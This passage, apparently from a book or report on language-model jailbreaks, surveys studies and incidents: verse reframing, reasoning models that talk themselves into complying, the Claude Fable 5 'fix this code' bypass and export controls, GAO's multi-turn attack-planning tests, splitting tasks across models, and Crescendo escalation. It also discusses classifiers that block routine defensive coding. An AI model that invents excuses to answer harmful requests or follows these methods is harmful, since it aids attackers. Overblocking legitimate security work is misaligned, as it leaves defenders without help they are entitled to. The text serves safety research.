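Verse can test whether style alone weakens refusals, because a poem needs no invented character or false credentials. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. They first wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit harmful instruction. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while GPT-5 nano gave none.

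The handwritten poems had no prose versions to compare them with, and the researchers could have happened to write especially effective ones. The larger experiment is more informative. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse using the same instructions. Each model received every request once in prose and once in verse:

| Developer | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
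|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Verse made unsafe answers about five times as common overall. The rate rose in all 12 categories of harm, from privacy (8.1% to 52.8%) to sexual content (11.9% to 36.5%). That breadth fits mismatched generalization, since refusal training probably contains few poems on any subject. Vulnerability was more closely related to which company made a model than to the model's size, so developers can evidently train models to resist verse.

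Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, smaller models were safer. The handwritten poems gave only limited evidence of this, with two, one and zero failures out of 20 from the largest model to the smallest, but the larger test showed the same order, with failure rates of 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor. Qwen's models showed the opposite pattern, with a failure rate of 69.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 55.4% for the flagship.

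Some of the measured effect may come from the grading. Three of the 25 tested models also voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The graders counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so even a useless answer could count. Five people checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers and mostly agreed with the graders. That supports the labels, but it doesn't show how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

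The experiment also doesn't separate rhythm from metaphor or storytelling. In later work, the same laboratory rewrote harmful requests in a wider range of literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones succeeded between 36.8% and 65.0% of the time, depending on the style. Verse is one of several styles with a large effect, so adding poems to the refusal examples might not make the other styles less effective.

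### When the model supplies the excuse

All these framings come from the user, but a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can also produce one itself. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, it may note that this is illegal, then suppose that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though the user never said so, and answer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, named this behavior and traced it to a common kind of training.

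Developers often create reasoning models by training an existing chat model on mathematics, science or programming problems with worked solutions. Yong and Bach compared several open-weight models before and after such training, using StrongREJECT's harmful requests without any jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. The later rates are high partly because the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the same threshold applied before training.

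Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models' excuses resembled the framings that users invent, such as fiction, education or security work. The excuses did not seem to come directly from the training data. One of the models, s1.1, had learned to reason from 1,000 examples, and a search of those examples found none of the phrases that commonly introduced its excuses.

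The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach then looked at activations in the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. As Zhao and colleagues had done with other models, they found one direction for how harmful the model judged a request to be and another for its tendency to comply. Whenever a sentence in the reasoning contained an excuse, they kept the preceding text and regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained one. Across 102 cases, the sentences with excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed the compliance score by −0.2 and the harmfulness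 score by 0.1.

This is strong evidence that the excuses affect the model's later behavior rather than merely accompany it. It also makes the two explanations for jailbreaks harder to separate. The model starts by representing the harm, as in a case of competing objectives, but its own reasoning then weakens that representation. Pushing the activations back towards harmfulness after an excuse restored many of the refusals.

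Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the pattern even more often. They used 2,000 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks and checked whether the reasoning behind each unsafe answer had first recognized the risk. DeepSeek-R1 had recognized it in 93.7% of its unsafe answers. But they define self-jailbreaking more broadly than Yong and Bach do. In 57% of these cases, the model decided that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable, and in 41% it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent. The innocent reinterpretations alone make up about 38% of all its unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.41), which is within Yong and Bach's range.

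A small amount of safety training greatly reduced the problem. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from its original chat model on the same 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about whether to answer a risky request. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on tests of science and mathematics. It still produced excuses in about 37% of the cases where it ended up answering safely, so the training mainly made it less likely to act on them. Yong and Bach's main tests did not include harmless requests, so they do not show whether the model also began refusing some of those.

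Adding the safety examples later, after reasoning training, may weaken the model's reasoning more. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a finished reasoning model, on the full set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach had drawn their 50. The average attack success rate over five tests fell from 39.8% to 14.9%, but the average score on reasoning tests also fell, from 85.8 to 77.0. Mao and colleagues' own method keeps the step where the model identifies the harm and rewrites only the part where it then justifies answering. This method lowered the attack success rate to 6.1% and the reasoning score only to 84.9. The two studies used different models and tests, so timing may not be the only reason their results differ.

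These findings help explain why reasoning had uneven effects in the 23-model study. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice a jailbreak, but also to justify answering. When Kimi K2.5 complied despite reasoning, it used about two and a half times as many reasoning tokens and gave justifications such as the information already being public. Whether extra reasoning makes a model safer seems to depend on what it was trained to do after noticing a risk.

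### Comparing current models

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. The index combines four public benchmarks with the company's own test of how well refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers, because that is how a motivated attacker would encounter them. A lower score for an open-weight model may therefore reflect the missing classifiers.

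The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out manipulation and bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since a claimed profession or a fictional setting should not change the right answer to any of the harmful requests. However, a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles requests where the user's role or purpose does matter.

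Gray Swan tested 54 models with both single messages and longer conversations, and reports results for biological and chemical weapons separately. A single attempt had a 6.2% chance of jailbreaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons, close to the rate for chemical weapons. These rates are far below those of the most vulnerable models in the 23-model study, but the two tests use different requests and attacks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

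### Disclosing a jailbreak to several companies

A program usually has one owner who can fix a security flaw in it, but when a jailbreak works on models from several companies, each company has to fix its own, and some may respond faster than others. If the person who found the jailbreak publishes it as soon as the first company has a fix, the other companies' models are exposed. Waiting for the last company's fix could keep the public uninformed indefinitely.

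The researcher behind the 23-model study began contacting companies in September 2025 and published a year later. Some companies had no established way to report a jailbreak. Others attached overlapping restrictions that made it difficult to coordinate with their competitors. Some developers fixed the problem, while others kept releasing vulnerable new models. xAI's Grok 4 had been among the easiest models to jailbreak in the fall of 2025, but in later testing it complied with only 20 of the 179 requests, though nothing confirms that the report was the reason.

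The researcher also had to decide what to publish. Customers and regulators can use results for each model to see which companies have weak safeguards, but attackers can use them to choose where to try first. Even naming the kinds of framing used could help someone reconstruct the prompt. The researcher accepted this risk because those kinds of framing were all already public, and shared the full prompt only with affected companies that could be reached. Government AI safety institutes can request the unredacted account.

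The researcher proposes a central organization to coordinate such reports, and advises other safety researchers to check, before releasing their tools, how easily someone could turn them into jailbreaks. The researcher had originally planned to open-source the code for generating training examples, including the prompt.

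## Claude Fable 5 and the request to fix code

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it, because researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards with an ordinary programming request. The model had refused to review some code for security problems but had agreed to fix the same code. The request used no persona, story or verse, and many security experts denied that it was a jailbreak.

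### From release to redeployment

Anthropic built two products on the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what followed. Most of the detail about June 11 and 12 comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources in the government and close to Anthropic.

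| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials about its researchers' findings | Unnamed sources, via Axios |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the new model | An unnamed official, via Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, via Axios |
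| June 12, about 5:30 p.m. | A letter informs Anthropic of export controls | Anthropic confirms the controls; the time is from Axios |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

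The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but that included some of Anthropic's own employees. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export, even on American soil. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised two US presidents, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that he thinks a full suspension was the government's real aim. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the report that officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model.

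How Amazon's findings led to the order is less certain. Kahn mentions a phone call between Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump then approved the restrictions. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

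### What the researchers asked for

What is publicly known about Amazon's paper comes mostly from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who set up programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon that reward people for reporting security flaws. Anthropic showed her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. When she published Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

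By her account, the researchers gathered open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic line, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 produced repairs. The researchers turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

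Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw. This may be the same set of scripts. The Washington Examiner quotes Moussouris as saying that the test scripts could become proof-of-concept code, meaning code that shows an attack is possible. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reported how often the request worked, or whether the first refusal came from the model or from a classifier.

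### Why a repair reveals the flaw

Suppose the restaurant with the secret sauce takes bookings online, and its website shows a booking's details to anyone who enters the booking number. To repair the code, a programmer has to notice that a check is missing, work out what a stranger could do as a result, and add a line that confirms who is asking. Anyone who reads the new line learns where the flaw was. A careful programmer also writes a test that requests another customer's booking and confirms that the site doesn't show it. If someone runs that test on the website of another restaurant that uses the same software without the repair, it retrieves a stranger's details.

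The diagnosis, the repair and the test could therefore all help an attacker who finds an unrepaired copy of the software in use. In July, Anthropic published more detail on Fable 5's safeguards and acknowledged that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch.

Reviewing code and fixing it thus both give the user knowledge of the flaw. To fix code, the model may have to supply the crucial information itself, as it does when it fills in a form. A safeguard that blocks the word "review" but allows the word "fix" stops only the people who ask for a review.

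Defenders and attackers differ mostly in ways the conversation doesn't show. The software's owner can install the repair, while an attacker wants to find copies without it. The model receives only some code and a short instruction. Anyone can download open-source code, so having it doesn't show who the user is.

Defense and attack overlap only partly, because attacking a real system often takes more than knowing about one flaw. The attacker has to exploit the flaw reliably and may need to combine it with others. The Amazon researchers needed several manual steps just to produce their test scripts. But defenders also do some of this further work. Stokel-Walker reports that when the internet company Cloudflare tested an earlier Mythos model on its own systems, the model combined minor flaws and wrote code to check whether attackers could exploit them. Mozilla used the same model to find 271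 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. Before that release, an attacker with the same list could have tried to use any of them against Firefox users.

### The government's case and Amazon's

The government's reasoning is known mainly through unnamed officials. According to CyberScoop, the administration concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. A second security researcher had claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its release.

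The concern was greater because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners. Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Kahn reports that it was also the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

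The government also had reason to worry about what Amazon's experiment could not show. Testing a model on known and planted flaws lets researchers check its answers and see whether a request gets past the safeguards, but it does not show what the model could find in unfamiliar code. On June 12, officials could not rule out that the same wording would get the model to do much more. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

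Anthropic's side disputes that the company had a fair chance to do so. The source at the company said the 90-minute demand came without any details of the threat. Another source said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. Both sides' accounts come from people with an interest in how the episode looks.

Amazon has said less. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, and that it does not share details of those discussions. The best case for Amazon is that its researchers got a new and unusually capable model to do something it had refused to do, and the company alerted the people responsible for national security. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model went offline, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely but does not rule it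 out.

Security researchers normally report a flaw to the company responsible before telling anyone else. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why Amazon had tested the safeguards. Researchers can have reasons to go elsewhere. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI companies listen to people who find jailbreaks but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. No public evidence shows that such frustrations influenced Amazon.

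### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic argued that the method had given nobody a new ability. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

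Anthropic also explained that Fable 5 had refused such routine work because its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classified Amazon's method as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets through a request the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and below universal ones.

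The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's paper were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the method was narrow, because weaker models could be expected to find easy flaws. A better test would use the same wording on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement did not describe such a test.

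Other testers support Anthropic's broader claim that the safeguards were strong. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5's safeguards also held in FAR.AI's July tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but Anthropic had added a new classifier by then, so those tests do not show how the June version would have done.

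### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris rejects the word altogether. She thinks the request worked because it was legitimate and defensive, and wrote in her Luta Security post, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defense.

About 100 security professionals, including staff of Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized it. According to Kahn, the signatories accepted that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were unique. They pointed out that security experts already used other models for the same work, including open ones that the government could not recall with an export order. Moussouris,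 who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models but not of what the researchers found.

Some critics also pointed to earlier export controls. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, and Moussouris says that browsers and websites consequently used weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a tool for finding flaws can also be used to attack others. Her other example is closer to this case. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.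 Moussouris was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

Whether the request was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant its safeguards to prevent. The categories that Anthropic published in July make this clearer, though they describe the safeguards at that time and may not match those of early June:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
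|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would easily miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
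| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

A request to fix code could belong in any of the last three categories. If someone has already identified the flaw, the work is benign. If the model has to find the flaw first, the risk depends on whether other models could have found it. The demonstration of an exploit looks like high-risk work and is the best reason to call Amazon's method a jailbreak. Moussouris's description seems more accurate for the rest of what the researchers did.

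These categories are also hard to apply in advance. Before the model has examined the code, neither the user nor a classifier reading the request can determine whether the code contains an easy flaw, a very difficult one or none. Whether Anthropic's rule on difficult flaws applies may therefore become clear only after the model has found one.

Anthropic changed its description of the finding. According to Axios, company officials told the administration on June 12 that the method did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. On June 30, Anthropic called it a minor bypass and announced a fix.

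### The new classifier

The fix was a new classifier that detects the behavior described in Amazon's paper. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that anything the model might reveal in the remaining cases would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Fable 5 can still find the flaws, and a filter tuned to one known technique offers no protection against undiscovered ones. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, whose announcement did not include the test behind it.

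Opus 4.8 is an odd substitute for a security fix because, according to Anthropic's own tests, it can find every flaw described in Amazon's paper and reproduce the exploit. An attacker with the same code might get much the same help after the block as before it, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. Sending requests to the weaker model makes sense mainly as a precaution against problems that Opus 4.8 cannot solve, but people with a legitimate need to solve those problems also lose access to the stronger model.

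Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had encountered the same trade-off with past-tense requests. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The signatories of the open letter recalled that security experts had joked about its safeguards on launch day.

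In July, Moussouris criticized the repair in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, so each false alarm leaves a defender with a weaker model. Most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. She also expects other US companies to make their safeguards stricter so that the government does not single them out. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders. She identifies defenders as the people harmed, but she did not measure how much work the classifier blocks.

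Anthropic promised to refine the classifier and reduce false alarms. It is unclear whether they have fallen since, because Anthropic's announcement did not include the rate at which harmless requests were blocked before or after the change.

### A scale for severity

The government treated Amazon's method as a national security threat, while Moussouris thought it was normal use of the product. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard way to settle at least part of such an argument. It rates flaws from 0 to 10 so that companies know which to fix first. AI developers had no similar scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the group also wants a standard definition of a universal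 jailbreak.

The draft that Anthropic published in July has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
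| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts are enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgment to raise it but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak relies on a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment and makes the finding informational.

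Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious. A jailbreak that did so today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary of the draft, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires.

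According to Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score zero or close to it for capability gain, so it would probably be rated informational. It would score high for discoverability, because its wording was short and ordinary and soon appeared in the headlines, but that would no longer matter. This result is convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the draft with its partners, but it is also consistent with the evidence from weaker models.

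The case also exposes a weakness in the draft. Researchers often test a jailbreak on known flaws because they can check the results, but using known flaws lowers the score for capability gain. An assessor who scored only the reported outputs could therefore rate a powerful method as harmless. To avoid this, someone would have to try the method on difficult, unknown flaws, which takes time and produces dangerous information if it succeeds. Moussouris argues that nobody can meaningfully fix the behavior, and she offers this as a reason to leave the model alone. Under the draft, it could instead be a reason to raise the severity, unless the score of zero has already ended the assessment.

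CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, recommended on June 26 that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet AI companies every month to review whether attackers or defenders were gaining an advantage. Anthropic set up a program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

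In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system modeled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft, which suggests, but does not prove, that the forum built on it.

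## US government investigators and conversations that outlast a refusal

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, posed as members of the public and asked four popular chatbots to help them plan attacks. The chatbots refused at first, but the investigators kept talking, and in less than 12 hours each chatbot had given them information that GAO considered good enough to act on. Most jailbreak tests grade single answers, whereas GAO judged what its investigators had gathered by the end of a long exchange.

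### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, covers two scenarios that the agency selected after talking to experts: an explosive attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators identified ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from usage statistics as the four most used platforms in April 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the four A to D.

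*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by the founder of a consultancy, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer. A test ended when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 working hours.

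All four platforms would have received a perfect score on a test that used only the prewritten prompts. Developers can train their models against published prompts but not against a follow-up invented on the spot. GAO described its techniques as common and did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much the investigators relied on false authority, splitting up the task or persistence.

GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, whether or not the plan was likely to succeed. To assess this, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and checked whether buying the suggested materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing, and for safety and time reasons they could not verify every step. The plans contained mistakes, and Mascaro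 (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions roads in the wrong place, which anyone who visited the site would notice.

All four platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account during or after the tests, but some of these responses came too late to matter. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) mentions only one deletion. Removing a conversation does little once the user has read it. A late suspension could still help if the company also alerted the police, since a real attack takes time to prepare. Hassan wants to require companies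 to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

### What four tests can establish

GAO tested each of the four platforms once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out, and all four tests succeeded. If each test had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time (0.47^4), so investigators with this much skill and patience probably succeed more often than not across the platforms as a group. The results are much weaker evidence about any one platform, because a single success could be luck.

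GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which plan. Even with the names, the platforms would be hard to compare, because two were tested on one scenario and two on the other. A more detailed plan might result from a weaker safeguard or an easier subject.

The companies responded in letters to GAO. Their main points, as Mascaro and Raw Story report them, were:

| Company | Platform | Reply |
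|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | A determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but Anthropic could not verify GAO's findings |
| Google | Gemini | GAO tested earlier models, and Google continues to improve them |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI welcomes the chance to respond and accepts that work remains |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | Safety improves with each release, and GAO used a paid US account, which has a lower risk profile and different moderation rules |

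SpaceXAI's point about the account explains why its system may have been more lenient, but an attacker can also pay for a subscription. Brinsa reports that the investigators began with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Google's point is stronger, because all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and tests of the old versions can't show whether they did.

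The companies' most serious objection was that GAO had no control group. Nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the tests do not show how much the chatbots added. On the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency accepts that the information was not new, but argues that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. That would be a substantial benefit to an attacker, but testing the claim requires a control group. The investigators may also have been faster than a typical attacker, because they posed as beginners but knew how to get around safeguards. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

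### Three answers out of 325

OpenAI and GAO judged the same conversations differently. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reported in its letter that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. GAO judged that the investigators had nevertheless obtained enough information to plan an attack.

Both judgments could be right for either of two reasons. One is that the three deficient answers contained most of the dangerous information. In that case, the low failure rate of 3 in 325, or 0.92%, is misleading mainly because the conversation was so long. If every answer independently failed at that rate, a user would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one deficient answer within 75 responses, and 95% within 325. A user who adapts to each answer could have better odds.

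The other possibility is that much of the useful information was in the 322 answers that passed. Suppose a customer wants to know how much mustard goes into the restaurant's secret sauce, and the assistant will answer only yes-or-no questions. No single answer gives the amount, but if it is a whole number of grams between 1 and 1,000, ten answers are enough to determine it, because each can halve the remaining range and 2^10 is 1,024.

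Information theory describes this with a sum. For a secret S and a series of answers A₁ to Aₙ,

total information about S = Σ I(S; Aₖ | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁)

Each term is the information that one answer adds to what the earlier answers revealed. A reviewer who grades answers separately can find every term acceptably small and still miss a large total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) base a definition of safety on this idea in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They argue that a developer would have to limit the total leakage of forbidden information, and that any such limit makes a model less useful because harmless answers often contain some of the same information.

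OpenAI's count is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Someone would have to read the three deficient answers and check whether the plan still worked without them.

### Splitting a goal between models

An attacker can split a harmful goal into pieces and send them to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The attacker gives the strong model the difficult but harmless parts and the weak model the easy but harmful ones. Neither model could do the whole job alone, because the strong one would refuse and the weak one lacks the ability.

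The researchers tested two ways of dividing the work. In the first, a person finds a natural split. To produce code with a hidden security flaw, for example, the strong model writes correct code and the weak model adds the flaw. In the second, the weak model does the dividing:

1. It reads the harmful task and writes related tasks that are harmless.
2. The strong model solves them.
3. The weak model uses those solutions as examples while it attempts the original task.

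Two models combined did much better than either alone at producing flawed code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts. In one test, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded 3% alone.

The strong model can behave as its developer intended and still contribute to the harm. More refusal training would not help unless the model also refused harmless tasks, such as writing correct code. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test what their model enables in combination with others. Their results depend on the gap in ability between the two models, because the weak model must be unable to do the whole task alone but capable enough to use the strong model's solutions.

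### Gradual escalation

A user can also begin with a general question and make each message slightly more specific or more harmful than the last, often by referring to something the model has just written. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft named this method Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. An automated version scored 29% to 61% higher than other leading jailbreaks on GPT-4, and 49% to 71% higher on Gemini Pro.

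Complying once seems to make a model more likely to comply again, as in Fu and colleagues' document experiments. The method may also exploit a gap in refusal training, because examples that pair one harmful question with one refusal do not teach a model to notice a gradual change over ten messages.

Human testers seem to be especially good at this kind of conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people hold several-turn conversations with models that used recent defenses. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, while automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defenses. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra turns from the effect of human ingenuity. GAO's investigators, who were also people using several turns,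 had a similar experience.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A safeguard has to check the whole conversation to catch harm that is visible only there. Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They collected harmful goals, including questions to answer, images to generate and jobs for AI agents, and split each into smaller tasks that looked harmless. Without a monitor, the split tasks got past GPT-4o's refusals 87% of the time on average.

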